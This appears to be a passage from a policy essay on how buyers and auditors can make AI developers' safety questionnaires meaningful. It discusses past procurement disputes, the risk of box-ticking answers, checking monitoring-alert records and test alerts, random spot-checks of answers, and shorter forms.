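In the nearest well-known case, a dispute over terms of use, the customer wanted fewer restrictions than the developer did. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance led it to refuse unrestricted use of its model.

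In 2024 the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated how well its AI-based scanners detected weapons, and the settlement let certain schools cancel their contracts. But the case concerned marketing claims about how well a product worked, not answers about the dangers of a frontier model.

Buyers may well have rejected suppliers over their safety answers without saying so publicly. Investors rarely explain why they passed on a deal, and buyers may tell a losing bidder only that another offer was better. Researchers could look for cases in government purchasing files, since public-records laws sometimes give access to scoring sheets and reasons for rejection. Buyers could help by recording which answers changed their decisions, and should reconsider whether to send the questionnaire if none ever do.

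### When forms become box-ticking

OpenAI's experience partly supports Lee and colleagues' warning about a "checkbox mentality". Before the Hugging Face incident, the company could have truthfully ticked boxes for monitoring, isolated test environments, incident plans and on-call staff.

Asking for evidence is only a partial remedy, and asking about a particular event is often more informative. A buyer could ask when a monitor last raised a serious alert, how long staff took to respond and whether they stopped the system. A company that has never had a serious alert can describe a drill instead.

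OpenAI's new rules would make such questions easier to answer. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An auditor or large customer could ask how many of these alerts occurred in the past quarter and how often staff missed the 30-minute limit. If the company reported no alerts, the auditor could trigger a test alert.

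Requesters can also demand full proof for a few answers chosen at random. If two of a company's 30 answers are false, checking five at random gives about a 31% chance of finding at least one false answer, and checking ten gives about 56%. The company would not know in advance which answers it had to prove, so it would have a reason to answer every question carefully. Small vendors would also have less to prepare than if they had to document every answer.

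A shorter form would leave more time to check the answers and act on them. Before sending it, the requester could decide which answers would end the deal, which would lead to a contract term and which would only prompt a conversation, then remove any question whose answer would do none of these. A public rater or researcher may still want the other answers for comparison, but a buyer with one busy procurement officer probably doesn't need them.
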